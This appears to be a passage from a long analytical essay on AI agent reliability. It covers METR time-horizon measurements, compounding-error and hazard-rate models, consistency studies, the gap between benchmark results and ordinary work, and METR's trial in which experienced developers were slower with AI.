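An agent that seems able to do every part of a long task may still fail at the whole. It may make occasional random mistakes, and a longer task gives it more chances to make one. Or the task may include something the agent can't do, in which case it will fail however often it tries. The difference matters to all three views of 2025. If random mistakes cause the failures, a small improvement in accuracy lets agents complete much longer tasks, as the trend view expects. If agents keep failing at the same tasks, they may lack an ability that current methods don't supply, or they may only lack a tool or a piece of information, as the deployment view holds.

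### How small errors add up

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that this probability never changes, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The agent's chance of completing n steps is then:

p^n

At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. The number of steps at which its success rate falls to some level s is:

n = ln s / ln p

If mistakes are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without one. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can complete.

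Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that this makes progress easy to underrate. The better of those two agents would score only half a percentage point higher on a test of single steps. Time horizons can keep doubling as long as the rate of mistakes keeps halving, even when scores on short tests have almost stopped rising. By contrast, Yann LeCun had used similar assumptions in 2023 to argue against LLMs, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

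Success rates can fit the formula for more than one reason. An agent might never slip but be unable to do one in every hundred kinds of step. If tasks draw their steps at random from a large pool, about 37% of 100-step tasks will contain none of the impossible kinds. The agent will complete those tasks every time and fail the others every time. Its average success rate will fall with task length just as it would if it made random slips, so telling the two kinds of agent apart requires running the same task repeatedly.

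### An agent's half-life

METR's tasks don't come divided into steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore counted the minutes a human expert would need instead. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute it survives. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. If it is constant, METR's 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length t is:

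2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success, because the agent has to finish both halves. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work, which explains how it could manage one-day tasks but not two-day ones.

A constant hazard also determines every other horizon:

horizon at p = h × ln p / ln 0.5

An agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Its 90% horizon is about one seventh of the 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. To go from succeeding at half the tasks of a given length to succeeding at 99% of them, an agent therefore needs a 50% horizon 69 times as long. That takes about 6.1 doublings, or 43 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months and 22 months at its latest estimate of 3.6 months. Each further nine of reliability,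 such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes another 12 months at the faster pace or 23 months at the slower one, which is close to what Karpathy remembered from Tesla.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's first results about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can make the whole task fail, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. The curve fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

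Under Ord's model, GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. *tdko's shortform* reported in August 2025 that METR's figure was about 25 minutes, so GPT-5 seemed less dependable on short tasks than Ord's model predicted.

This result is weaker than it looks, because METR had not yet corrected the mistake in its software. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the mistake had lowered 80% horizons for all models. Zhao (2026) refitted the original data in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* and found a slope of 1.110 for GPT-5's curve, which makes the 80% horizon about 29% of the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon stays at 137 minutes, GPT-5's 80% horizon is 39 minutes, not far from Ord's 44.

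Claude Opus 4.6 departs further from the prediction of Ord's model. Its 50% horizon of 12 hours implies an 80% horizon of almost four hours, but METR estimated a little over one. A few failures on very short tasks caused much of this gap. When METR recalculated without them, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to more than two, compared with the three that the model predicts. METR fits only two numbers to each agent's results, so its 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. METR warns that better results on very long tasks can even lower it.

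### Giving an agent the same task again

Repeated attempts at the same task provide better evidence. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were all random slips and every minute of work carried the same risk, its chance of success would range from about 63% on the shortest of these tasks to 40% on the longest. Six attempts at the same task would then all have the same result only 3 to 7% of the time. They did so on about two-thirds of the tasks, so some tasks must have been much harder for GPT-5 than others that take people about as long. The mixed results on the remaining third show that chance mattered too.

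*How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in METR's 2025 data, so each third was fewer than five tasks. But the pattern is not unique to GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian found across 26 models that repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome much more often than they would if they were independent.

When a user can easily check the result, retrying is worthwhile on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds, but it wastes money on tasks the agent always fails. Those consistent failures are the natural place to look for a missing capability, but they aren't enough to show one. An agent with a 5% chance of success will fail six times in a row about three-quarters of the time. Even if its chance is zero, it may lack only one fact or a suitable tool, or the task itself may be faulty.

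A later model trained in the same way may succeed within months on tasks that an earlier one never solved. METR's March 2026 comparison includes three public tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 failed every time. Opus 4.6, released three months later, solved one on every attempt, another on 83% of attempts, and the third on none. Three tasks are too few to support a general rule.

An agent that slips at random may still lack a capability. For example, an agent that could not notice its own mistakes would fail on the attempts where it made one and succeed on the others.

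### Whether the risk changes during a task

Mixing easy and hard tasks can also make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and eight hours on the other half. Across all tasks, its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes and its 50% horizon is about an hour and a half. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.22, compared with 0.32 for each kind of task alone. The agent succeeds on 25% of eight-hour tasks, but with a constant hazard and a half-life of an hour and a half, it would succeed on less than 3%. Its failure rate appears to fall over time because nearly all the long tasks it completes are of the easy kind.

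Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote. In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out. It gives the chance of success as:

exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the time scale, and κ determines whether the hazard stays constant during a task (κ = 1), rises (κ > 1) or falls (κ < 1). Hamilton found κ values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models failed less overall, but their κ values showed no clear trend.

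Hamilton suggested that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, and that they may be better at correcting errors. If so, this would be evidence of a missing capability, because people would have an ability to recover from errors and newer models weren't gaining it. In February, Ord accepted the analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Hamilton was more cautious, because the data were limited and METR's own curve fitted them about equally well.

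In November 2026 Zhao proved that curves of this kind can't show that the hazard falls. The same curve could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard but differ in difficulty, or from tasks whose hazard rises. Repeated runs can help distinguish these cases. If the hazard is constant within each task, succeeding twice at one task is as likely as succeeding once at a task of the same kind that is twice as long. The length at which an agent succeeds twice in a row half the time should therefore be exactly half its ordinary 50% horizon, whatever the mixture of tasks. It should be shorter if the hazard falls during a task, and longer if the hazard rises.

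Zhao estimates that, for leading models, this length is typically about 76% of the ordinary horizon on METR's original tasks and 70% on the revised ones. Zhao also cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the length at which four runs all succeed is about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for one run, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard in any model. In the original data, Zhao found some evidence of a rising hazard in all five leading models. In the revised data, the evidence for a rising hazard was mixed, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same among long tasks as among short ones, which nobody can check from these data.

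If the hazard does seem to rise, an agent's mistakes may make further mistakes more likely, or the difficulty of a task for an agent may grow faster than the time people need to complete it. METR's data don't show which explanation is right, because each task appears at only one length.

### Errors that breed errors

In 2025, Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

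Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in this first experiment, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. A model that stayed at 99% accuracy would have got through 69 turns about half the time. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the sessions went on, unlike the constant accuracy assumed in p^n. People usually get better at a task with practice.

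The researchers then tested whether the growing length of the input or the mistakes in it caused the decline. They replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up record containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, very large models remained almost perfectly accurate, so greater size had largely solved the problem of length. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less prone to this than smaller ones. This may be because the models are trained to predict text, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

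Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect. When the Qwen3 models could reason, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. A weakness that remains in larger models is therefore not necessarily permanent, since another part of current methods removed this one. Reasoning may have helped because it kept the models from relying on their earlier answers. The models did not refer back to those answers in their reasoning, and removing the history from the input also helped models that did not reason. The remedy may therefore not work for tasks such as a programming project that lasts several days, where later work has to build on earlier work, including its mistakes.

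In another test, the models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. Without reasoning, even very large models could add no more than six with 80% accuracy. With reasoning, the limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error in every 10,000 steps. Yet it had only an even chance of completing a programming task that takes a person about two hours. It probably failed such tasks more because it had trouble deciding which steps to take than because it made mistakes in routine ones.

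Sinha and colleagues caution that success on their task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient. The task has only one correct way to do it, and the scoring gives no credit for correcting a mistake. However, they found the same effect of earlier errors on more realistic tests of agents, including a simulated online shop.

### Consistency as distinct from accuracy

An agent that completes half its tasks every time and another that completes every task half the time have the same accuracy, but only the first lets a manager learn what to give it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, developed measures that separate the two. For a task on which an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts, they define consistency as:

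(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.

The Princeton team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks for a simulated airline from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. They calculated an overall reliability score from how consistent each agent was, how robust it was to such changes and how well it estimated its own success.

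Over the 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Agents that solved a task once often failed on another attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Across attempts, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. Most handled broken tools well, but rewording a request could make them fail. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA it was not a much better guide to which answers were wrong.

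These results seriously challenge the reading of METR's trend as a trend in dependability. But the consistency score makes slow progress look worse than it is. A model that fails a task five times out of five scores 1. If its successor succeeds three times, the score falls to 0.04, although most users would call that an improvement. Successive models could therefore show little gain in consistency for years, even as they progress from never completing a task to sometimes and then always completing it, on one task after another. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each.

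Consistency matters more when nobody checks an agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. They think human review helped coding assistants spread despite their faults. Such review may also help explain programmers' early lead, along with the fact that computers can check code automatically. An airline's customer has nobody to review a refund before it goes through, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the airline tests.

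### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

METR says some work is worth automating only if agents succeed at least 98% of the time, particularly where failure has serious consequences and the result is hard to check. For such work, a 99% horizon would be more useful than a 50% one. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than the 228 in its entire revised set. Many of these tasks would have to be very short, and it is hard to design such short tasks and to time people doing them.

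The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If scoring errors made 2% of them impossible to pass, a perfect agent would succeed only 98% of the time, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

METR also cannot reliably calculate the figure from a curve fitted to its current tasks. The table shows what three curves imply for an agent with GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
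|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 44 minutes | 2 minutes |
| METR's curve with a slope of 1 | 34 minutes | 1 minute 23 seconds |
| Weibull with κ = 0.6 | 21 minutes | 7 seconds |

The curves' horizons differ by a factor of about two at 80% success and about 17 at 99%. Hamilton and Ord both concluded that the data can't determine which curve is right at such high success rates. Even the 80% horizon depends on whether it is estimated for a task of typical difficulty or for one drawn at random from tasks of the same length. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, gave each task its own difficulty and found that these two estimates differed by about a factor of ten.

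METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates to each other. If it does, the choice of curve determines how long it will take for agents that complete a task half the time to become reliable enough to do it unsupervised. Under the Weibull curve in the table, going from 50% to 99% reliability takes about ten doublings instead of six. Ten doublings would take roughly three years if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and six years if it doubles every seven months, even if current methods can supply every capability that agents lack.

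## How far test results carry over to ordinary work

A longer time horizon means agents are closer to being dependable only on work that resembles METR's tasks. If the abilities behind METR's trend are general, agents should also improve at messy work, perhaps from a lower starting point. If those abilities come from practice on tasks that can be graded automatically, agents could complete week-long programming tasks and still be poor at an ordinary job.

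### What METR's tasks leave out

METR cautions that even an agent with an eight-hour horizon could not automate every job, partly because most jobs involve dealing with other people and do not consist of well-specified tasks that a program can score. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that most AI benchmarks share this limitation.

METR times its tasks using newcomers, who may take much longer than people who already know the code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports a small experiment on METR's own code in which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained it. A task that METR would count as three hours long might therefore take an insider 10 to 36 minutes.

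METR's tasks also include no repeated exchanges with a person. In January 2026, METR published a list of the measure's limits by one of its main authors, who said this omission makes the meaning of very long horizons unclear. An agent with a three-year horizon might need a manager's usual feedback to complete a three-year project, or it might need none, and no task in the set tests which is true. The author also warned that an agent that needs help half as often may not save half the labor, because its remaining failures are likely to be more complicated.

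Automatically scored tests can also overstate what models can do in practice, because any task that a program can score can be used for reinforcement learning, and laboratories train their models heavily on such tasks. To avoid this, a tester would have to write tasks more realistic than the laboratories' own, which the author considered hard.

Results change a lot outside METR's main fields. Horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Even within programming, a task's length can be a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark uses jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but price didn't predict success,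 and the author did not know why.

### Messier tasks in the first data

METR tested the effect of messiness in its original study. Its researchers checked the longer tasks for 16 features that make real work harder, such as a new kind of situation, a limited resource or a need to coordinate with others in real time, and gave each task one point per feature.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict. Each additional point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. But when the researchers divided the tasks into a cleaner and a messier half, success rates had risen at a similar pace in both, with no sign of levelling off in the messier half.

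METR's study is the best early evidence that AI progress on messy work follows the same trend as on cleaner work, after a delay. But even the messier half of its tasks was fairly clean. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The study shows that a little mess did not slow progress, but it did not directly test the amount found in most jobs.

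### Code that passes its tests and code that a project would accept

A test suite can confirm that a program works, but a project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, includes its own tests and follows the project's conventions. In August, METR (2025) compared the two standards by having an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks in the projects' real code. The tasks came from the trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down.

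The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR then reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and judged that a maintainer could not have accepted any of them without changes. Typical faults were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. For the attempts that passed every test, METR estimated that a person would still need 20 to 30 minutes on average to make the code acceptable, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

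None of the 15 attempts was accepted, but with so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could be as high as about 18%. The estimated repair time also makes the result look less bleak, since an agent that does two-thirds of a job can still be useful. Many of the faults concerned conventions that a project could write down for the agent, so they are weak evidence that the model lacked a capability.

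METR ran a larger comparison in March 2026. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of how well AI repairs real software. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. The maintainers' approval rate for AI-written changes also rose more slowly than the automatic scores, by nearly 10 percentage points a year, though METR considered this finding only suggestive. The agents had one attempt each, whereas human programmers normally get comments and revise their work.

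The gap between the two standards remained, but the acceptance rate was about half, up from zero the year before. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the studies used different projects and reviewers.

### Tasks that call for judgment

Research, unlike a software repair with a known purpose, involves deciding what to attempt. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. METR thought the model could probably not carry out frontier research projects lasting several weeks fully and reliably.

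METR's later evaluations included both kinds of task. In September, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 five tasks. One was a version of a popular competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, with results measured by a clock and an error score. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests conceptual reasoning using arguments that people have rated. METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up from an earlier model, Fable 5.1, but limited this conclusion to verifiable tasks. The conclusion rested mainly on the training competition and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summaries of both evaluations.

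The update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November focused on judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. They did this worse than people, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

Newsroom America wrote that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article quotes METR's grade for newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements conflict if the bar is usefulness. The grade is better evidence because it is in METR's own words and shows a change over time. On either account, no model was clearly good at designing evaluations.

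Designing an evaluation is a fair example of work that is hard to verify. A design can run without errors and still measure something nobody needs to know, and an expert has to read it to find out. But models moved from clearly below the bar to its edge within a year, which is some evidence against the view that current methods don't improve judgment at all. Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended tasks, welcomed the new evaluations and said that much more work was needed. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

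### What OpenAI and Google recorded of their own work

Unlike outside testers, AI companies can observe how often agents succeed at tasks that employees give them during the working day.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, gave a first set of results. It announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents were taking on more complex tasks and succeeding more often. Fortune (2026) reported that several teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems, because agents now handled much of that work. But a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

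A second post with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on 18 November and described a "jagged frontier" of uneven performance. Udinmwen (2026) reported the main figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which involve monitoring a model's training for signs of trouble. They failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the software that runs a trained model. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

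The failures in inference may come more from the size of the existing system and from knowledge its engineers have never written down than from a lack of automatic checks. Engineers can test whether inference software gives the right output and how fast it runs. "Messy" covers several different obstacles, and reinforcement learning may help with only some of them.

Google's evidence supports the same conclusion but is less detailed. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models from October, found no significant speedup of AI research from start to finish. Some parts of the work were being automated, but people remained involved.

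### A gap of 33 or 41 times

Ramez Naam used both companies' data to argue that well-known forecasts greatly overstate what agents can do. Naam calculated that, at 80% success, extrapolating METR's results gives horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI recorded on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the factors were 111 and 114. Naam does not blame the forecasters, who had no data from real work, but thinks they should now use it.

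Naam estimated the longer METR horizons in this comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The estimated 80% horizon for the leading model on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which Naam put at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The companies' own 80% horizons must therefore have been about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

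An 80% horizon of 12 minutes and success at 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours both fit a curve of METR's type with a slope of about 0.6, assuming that the two figures measure time in the same way. On that curve, success falls slowly as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is a little over two hours, and the chance of completing a task of three working days is about 20%. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that its agents carry out tasks of a few days, even though a researcher who wanted to be 80% sure of success could give them only tasks of 12 minutes or less.

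The two kinds of horizon are also measured on different tasks. METR selects its tasks in advance, removes faulty ones and gives every model largely the same set. Employees choose what to give their agents, and their choices change as the agents improve. A researcher who finds that an agent can handle routine repairs will start giving it harder problems of the same length. The success rate could then stay level even as the agent improved.

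In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, including that ECI might not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic might be far ahead of its rivals. The choice of measure matters because the whole comparison depends on converting ECI into hours. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company had not published comparable figures, and criticized it for having METR redact the strongest evidence from a report on its research. A lead for Anthropic could help explain the factor of 133, which compares OpenAI's agents with the best model from any company, but not the factor of 33, for which Naam matched the models.

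The third objection, that some tasks are impossible, could explain much more. Suppose that 15% of employees' requests can't succeed however good the agent is, because the idea is wrong or the data don't exist. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, the 94% horizon is a sixteenth of the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of it. The impossible requests would therefore shorten the measured 80% horizon by a factor of four. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. Strict reviewers have the same effect. In METR's study, maintainers approved only 68% of changes that their projects had once accepted.

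The difference between insiders and newcomers could account for most of the rest. If OpenAI's hours are those of its own researchers, they are much shorter than METR's hours for the same work. A factor of eight, well within the range METR found on its own code, multiplied by a factor of four for impossible requests, gives 32. No measurement shows that the gap arose this way, but a 33-fold difference in horizons need not mean an equal difference in ability.

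The factor for insiders comes from what they have learned on the job, which lets them do a contractor's three-hour task in 20 minutes. A manager will compare an agent with existing staff, who have that knowledge, and Patel complained that agents do not acquire it. So part of Naam's gap may reflect the value of continual learning, even if the agents do as well as any newcomer could.

### A missing capability or a delay

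If the whole 33-fold gap is real, and horizons on ordinary work grow at the same rate as those METR measures, ordinary work lags by about five doublings. That is 18 months at METR's latest doubling time, or almost three years at its original one. Companies' predictions for 2025 would then have been a few years too early. But if reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks doesn't build the abilities that ordinary work requires, the gap can't be converted into a fixed delay, because horizons on ordinary work would grow more slowly than METR's and the delay would lengthen every year.

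Computer use is an encouraging precedent for the first reading. Time horizons for computer use were once 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, a gap at least as large as Naam's, yet by March 2026 a model matched people on OSWorld's short, automatically checked tasks. Laboratories can therefore close a gap quickly once they have something to train on, but they may not have that for taste in video editing or the choice of a research question.

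The growth rate on messy tasks matters more than the current size of the gap. The table shows how long an 80% horizon would take to rise from OpenAI's 12 minutes to an eight-hour working day, a little over five doublings.

| Doubling time on ordinary work | Time to reach eight hours |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.6 years |
| 7 months | 3.1 years |
| 12 months | 5.3 years |
| 24 months | 10.6 years |

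Karpathy's estimate of a decade would be about right if time horizons on ordinary work doubled every two years. He could be right even if progress continued and no single ability were wholly absent.

Naam thinks the gap is already widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either forecast implied. This is the most direct evidence against a fixed delay, but it covers only four months. If METR's horizon doubled every 3.6 months and OpenAI's every seven, the ratio between them would grow by only about 45% in that time, and more than ninefold over two years. A change in what employees asked for could easily produce or hide a 45% difference. The slower rise in maintainers' approval also suggests a widening gap, but METR's first study of messiness and the better grades for evaluation design suggest that agents are also improving at work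 that is harder to check.

These results don't yet establish a growth rate for messy work. They are stronger evidence against the claim that current methods produce no progress on such work than against the claim that progress is slower. To measure the rate, a company could keep a fixed sample of real requests, including ones that failed, and give it to each new model. The same experts would judge the results without knowing which model produced them, and employees who knew the project would supply the human completion times. Giving people the same sample would show how many requests were impossible.

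Laboratories could not identify the cause from a growth rate alone, but they could investigate it by comparing versions of one model before and after additional reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. If the later version improved nearly as much on the fixed sample of ordinary work as on tests like METR's, the training would be building general skills. If it improved only on the tests, more training of the same kind would do little for ordinary work. The comparison should also include a version with access to the project's notes and past discussions. If that access improved results greatly, the agent had mainly lacked information.

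## The developer trial that found a slowdown, and its follow-up

A model that does better on tests does not necessarily make its users faster. METR studied this in early 2025 by timing experienced programmers on their ordinary work, with AI on some tasks and without it on others. The programmers were slower with AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

The slowdown has at least four possible explanations. The models may have lacked the unwritten knowledge that longtime contributors have. The programmers may have been too new to the tools. Their projects may have been unusually hard for AI. Or the models of early 2025 may have been too weak, in which case the result soon went out of date. A second METR experiment and several studies of programmers' output bear on these explanations, though none clearly distinguishes between them.

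### How the trial worked

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects were about ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

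Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and broke up any that would take more than about two hours. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

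When AI was available, developers could choose any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a chat window and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. The models were mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers usually recorded their screens, submitted their work to the project for its normal review, and reported how long they had spent, including on any corrections the reviewer wanted.

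Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, METR could keep the work roughly constant and measure the time it took. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and AI can raise both without getting more work done, by writing wordier code or splitting one change into several.

### A slowdown that felt like a speedup

To estimate the effect of AI, METR fitted this equation to the 246 tasks:

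log T = α + β × A + δ × log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain. Including F lets the equation compare tasks of similar expected difficulty. The percentage change in time due to AI is e^β − 1. METR estimated β at about 0.17, which means tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%.

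A simple comparison of average times gives a larger slowdown of 34%. But the AI group had, by chance, slightly harder tasks. The developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, and the others 106. The equation corrects for this difference.

The table shows what each group's answer implies for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI |
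|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 (102 to 139) |

METR offered the experts up to $50 or $100 for an accurate answer, so they had a reason to take care. The developers were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, whether or not they could use AI. They misjudged the usefulness of AI in particular, and they barely changed their minds after weeks of using it.

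The interval is wide, so 19% is a rough figure. But even the lower end of the interval contradicts the developers' belief that AI had saved them a fifth of their time.

Times for individual tasks varied by far more than the average effect of AI. One participant was the sole active maintainer of jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. He did 19 tasks, nine of them with AI. Two of those nine took more than four hours each, although he had expected one to take 30 minutes and the other an hour. But he also misjudged tasks he did without AI. One took 6 minutes when he had expected 20, and another took 90 when he had expected 60. Measuring the size of AI's effect therefore requires many tasks, though one developer's account can suggest why it helped or hindered.

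### What the screen recordings showed

METR's researchers labelled 143 hours of recordings by hand, noting about every ten seconds what the developer was doing. They kept the 74 recordings that were complete and matched the developer's reported time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They were also idle somewhat more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%.

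This doesn't fully explain why AI felt faster. Perhaps some developers judged tasks by effort rather than time. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, so most of them presumably benefited from it somehow. The jsdom maintainer enjoyed repetitive work more when he treated it as a game of getting the agent to do everything with as little help as possible, but he did not think this made him faster.

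The misjudgment was probably also a cause of the slowdown. Developers were free to ignore the AI, so someone who could tell when it was wasting time would have stopped using it. They kept using it at least partly because they thought it was saving time.

### Twenty possible causes

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five of them:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI.
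- They knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable.
- The AI lacked knowledge of the project that nobody had written down.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour on an attempt he then threw away.

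Six other explanations looked unlikely, most of them involving faults in the experiment. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it, so an unfamiliar editor did not cause the slowdown. Those who completed every task they had committed to were 21% slower with AI, so selective dropping of tasks probably did not produce the result. The slowdown was almost the same whether time was measured from screen recordings or reported by the developers, and it also appeared under other statistical methods. Developers rarely broke the rules, using AI on only three of 54 recorded tasks for which METR had forbidden it. When AI was allowed, they used it on most tasks and mostly chose models that were among the best at the time.

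The evidence on the remaining nine causes was unclear. Several concern whether the trial reflected normal work. Some developers said they had used AI too much because they were in an experiment, the tasks were shorter than usual, and developers chose the order of their tasks. They may also have done more work on the AI tasks, since they wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time. But that difference could be due to chance, more code isn't always more work, and the developers who said AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the others.

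Corrections after review took an average of 15 minutes for AI-assisted work and 9 minutes for other work, but this difference could be due to chance. METR could not rule out that developers were slower partly because they waited for answers, preferred ease to speed, or lacked skill with the tools. It also did not test more expensive ways to use the models, such as having many copies attempt a task and picking the best result.

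METR warned against relying much on any one of these comparisons, because 16 developers are too few to divide into groups reliably.

### Unwritten knowledge and ignored instructions

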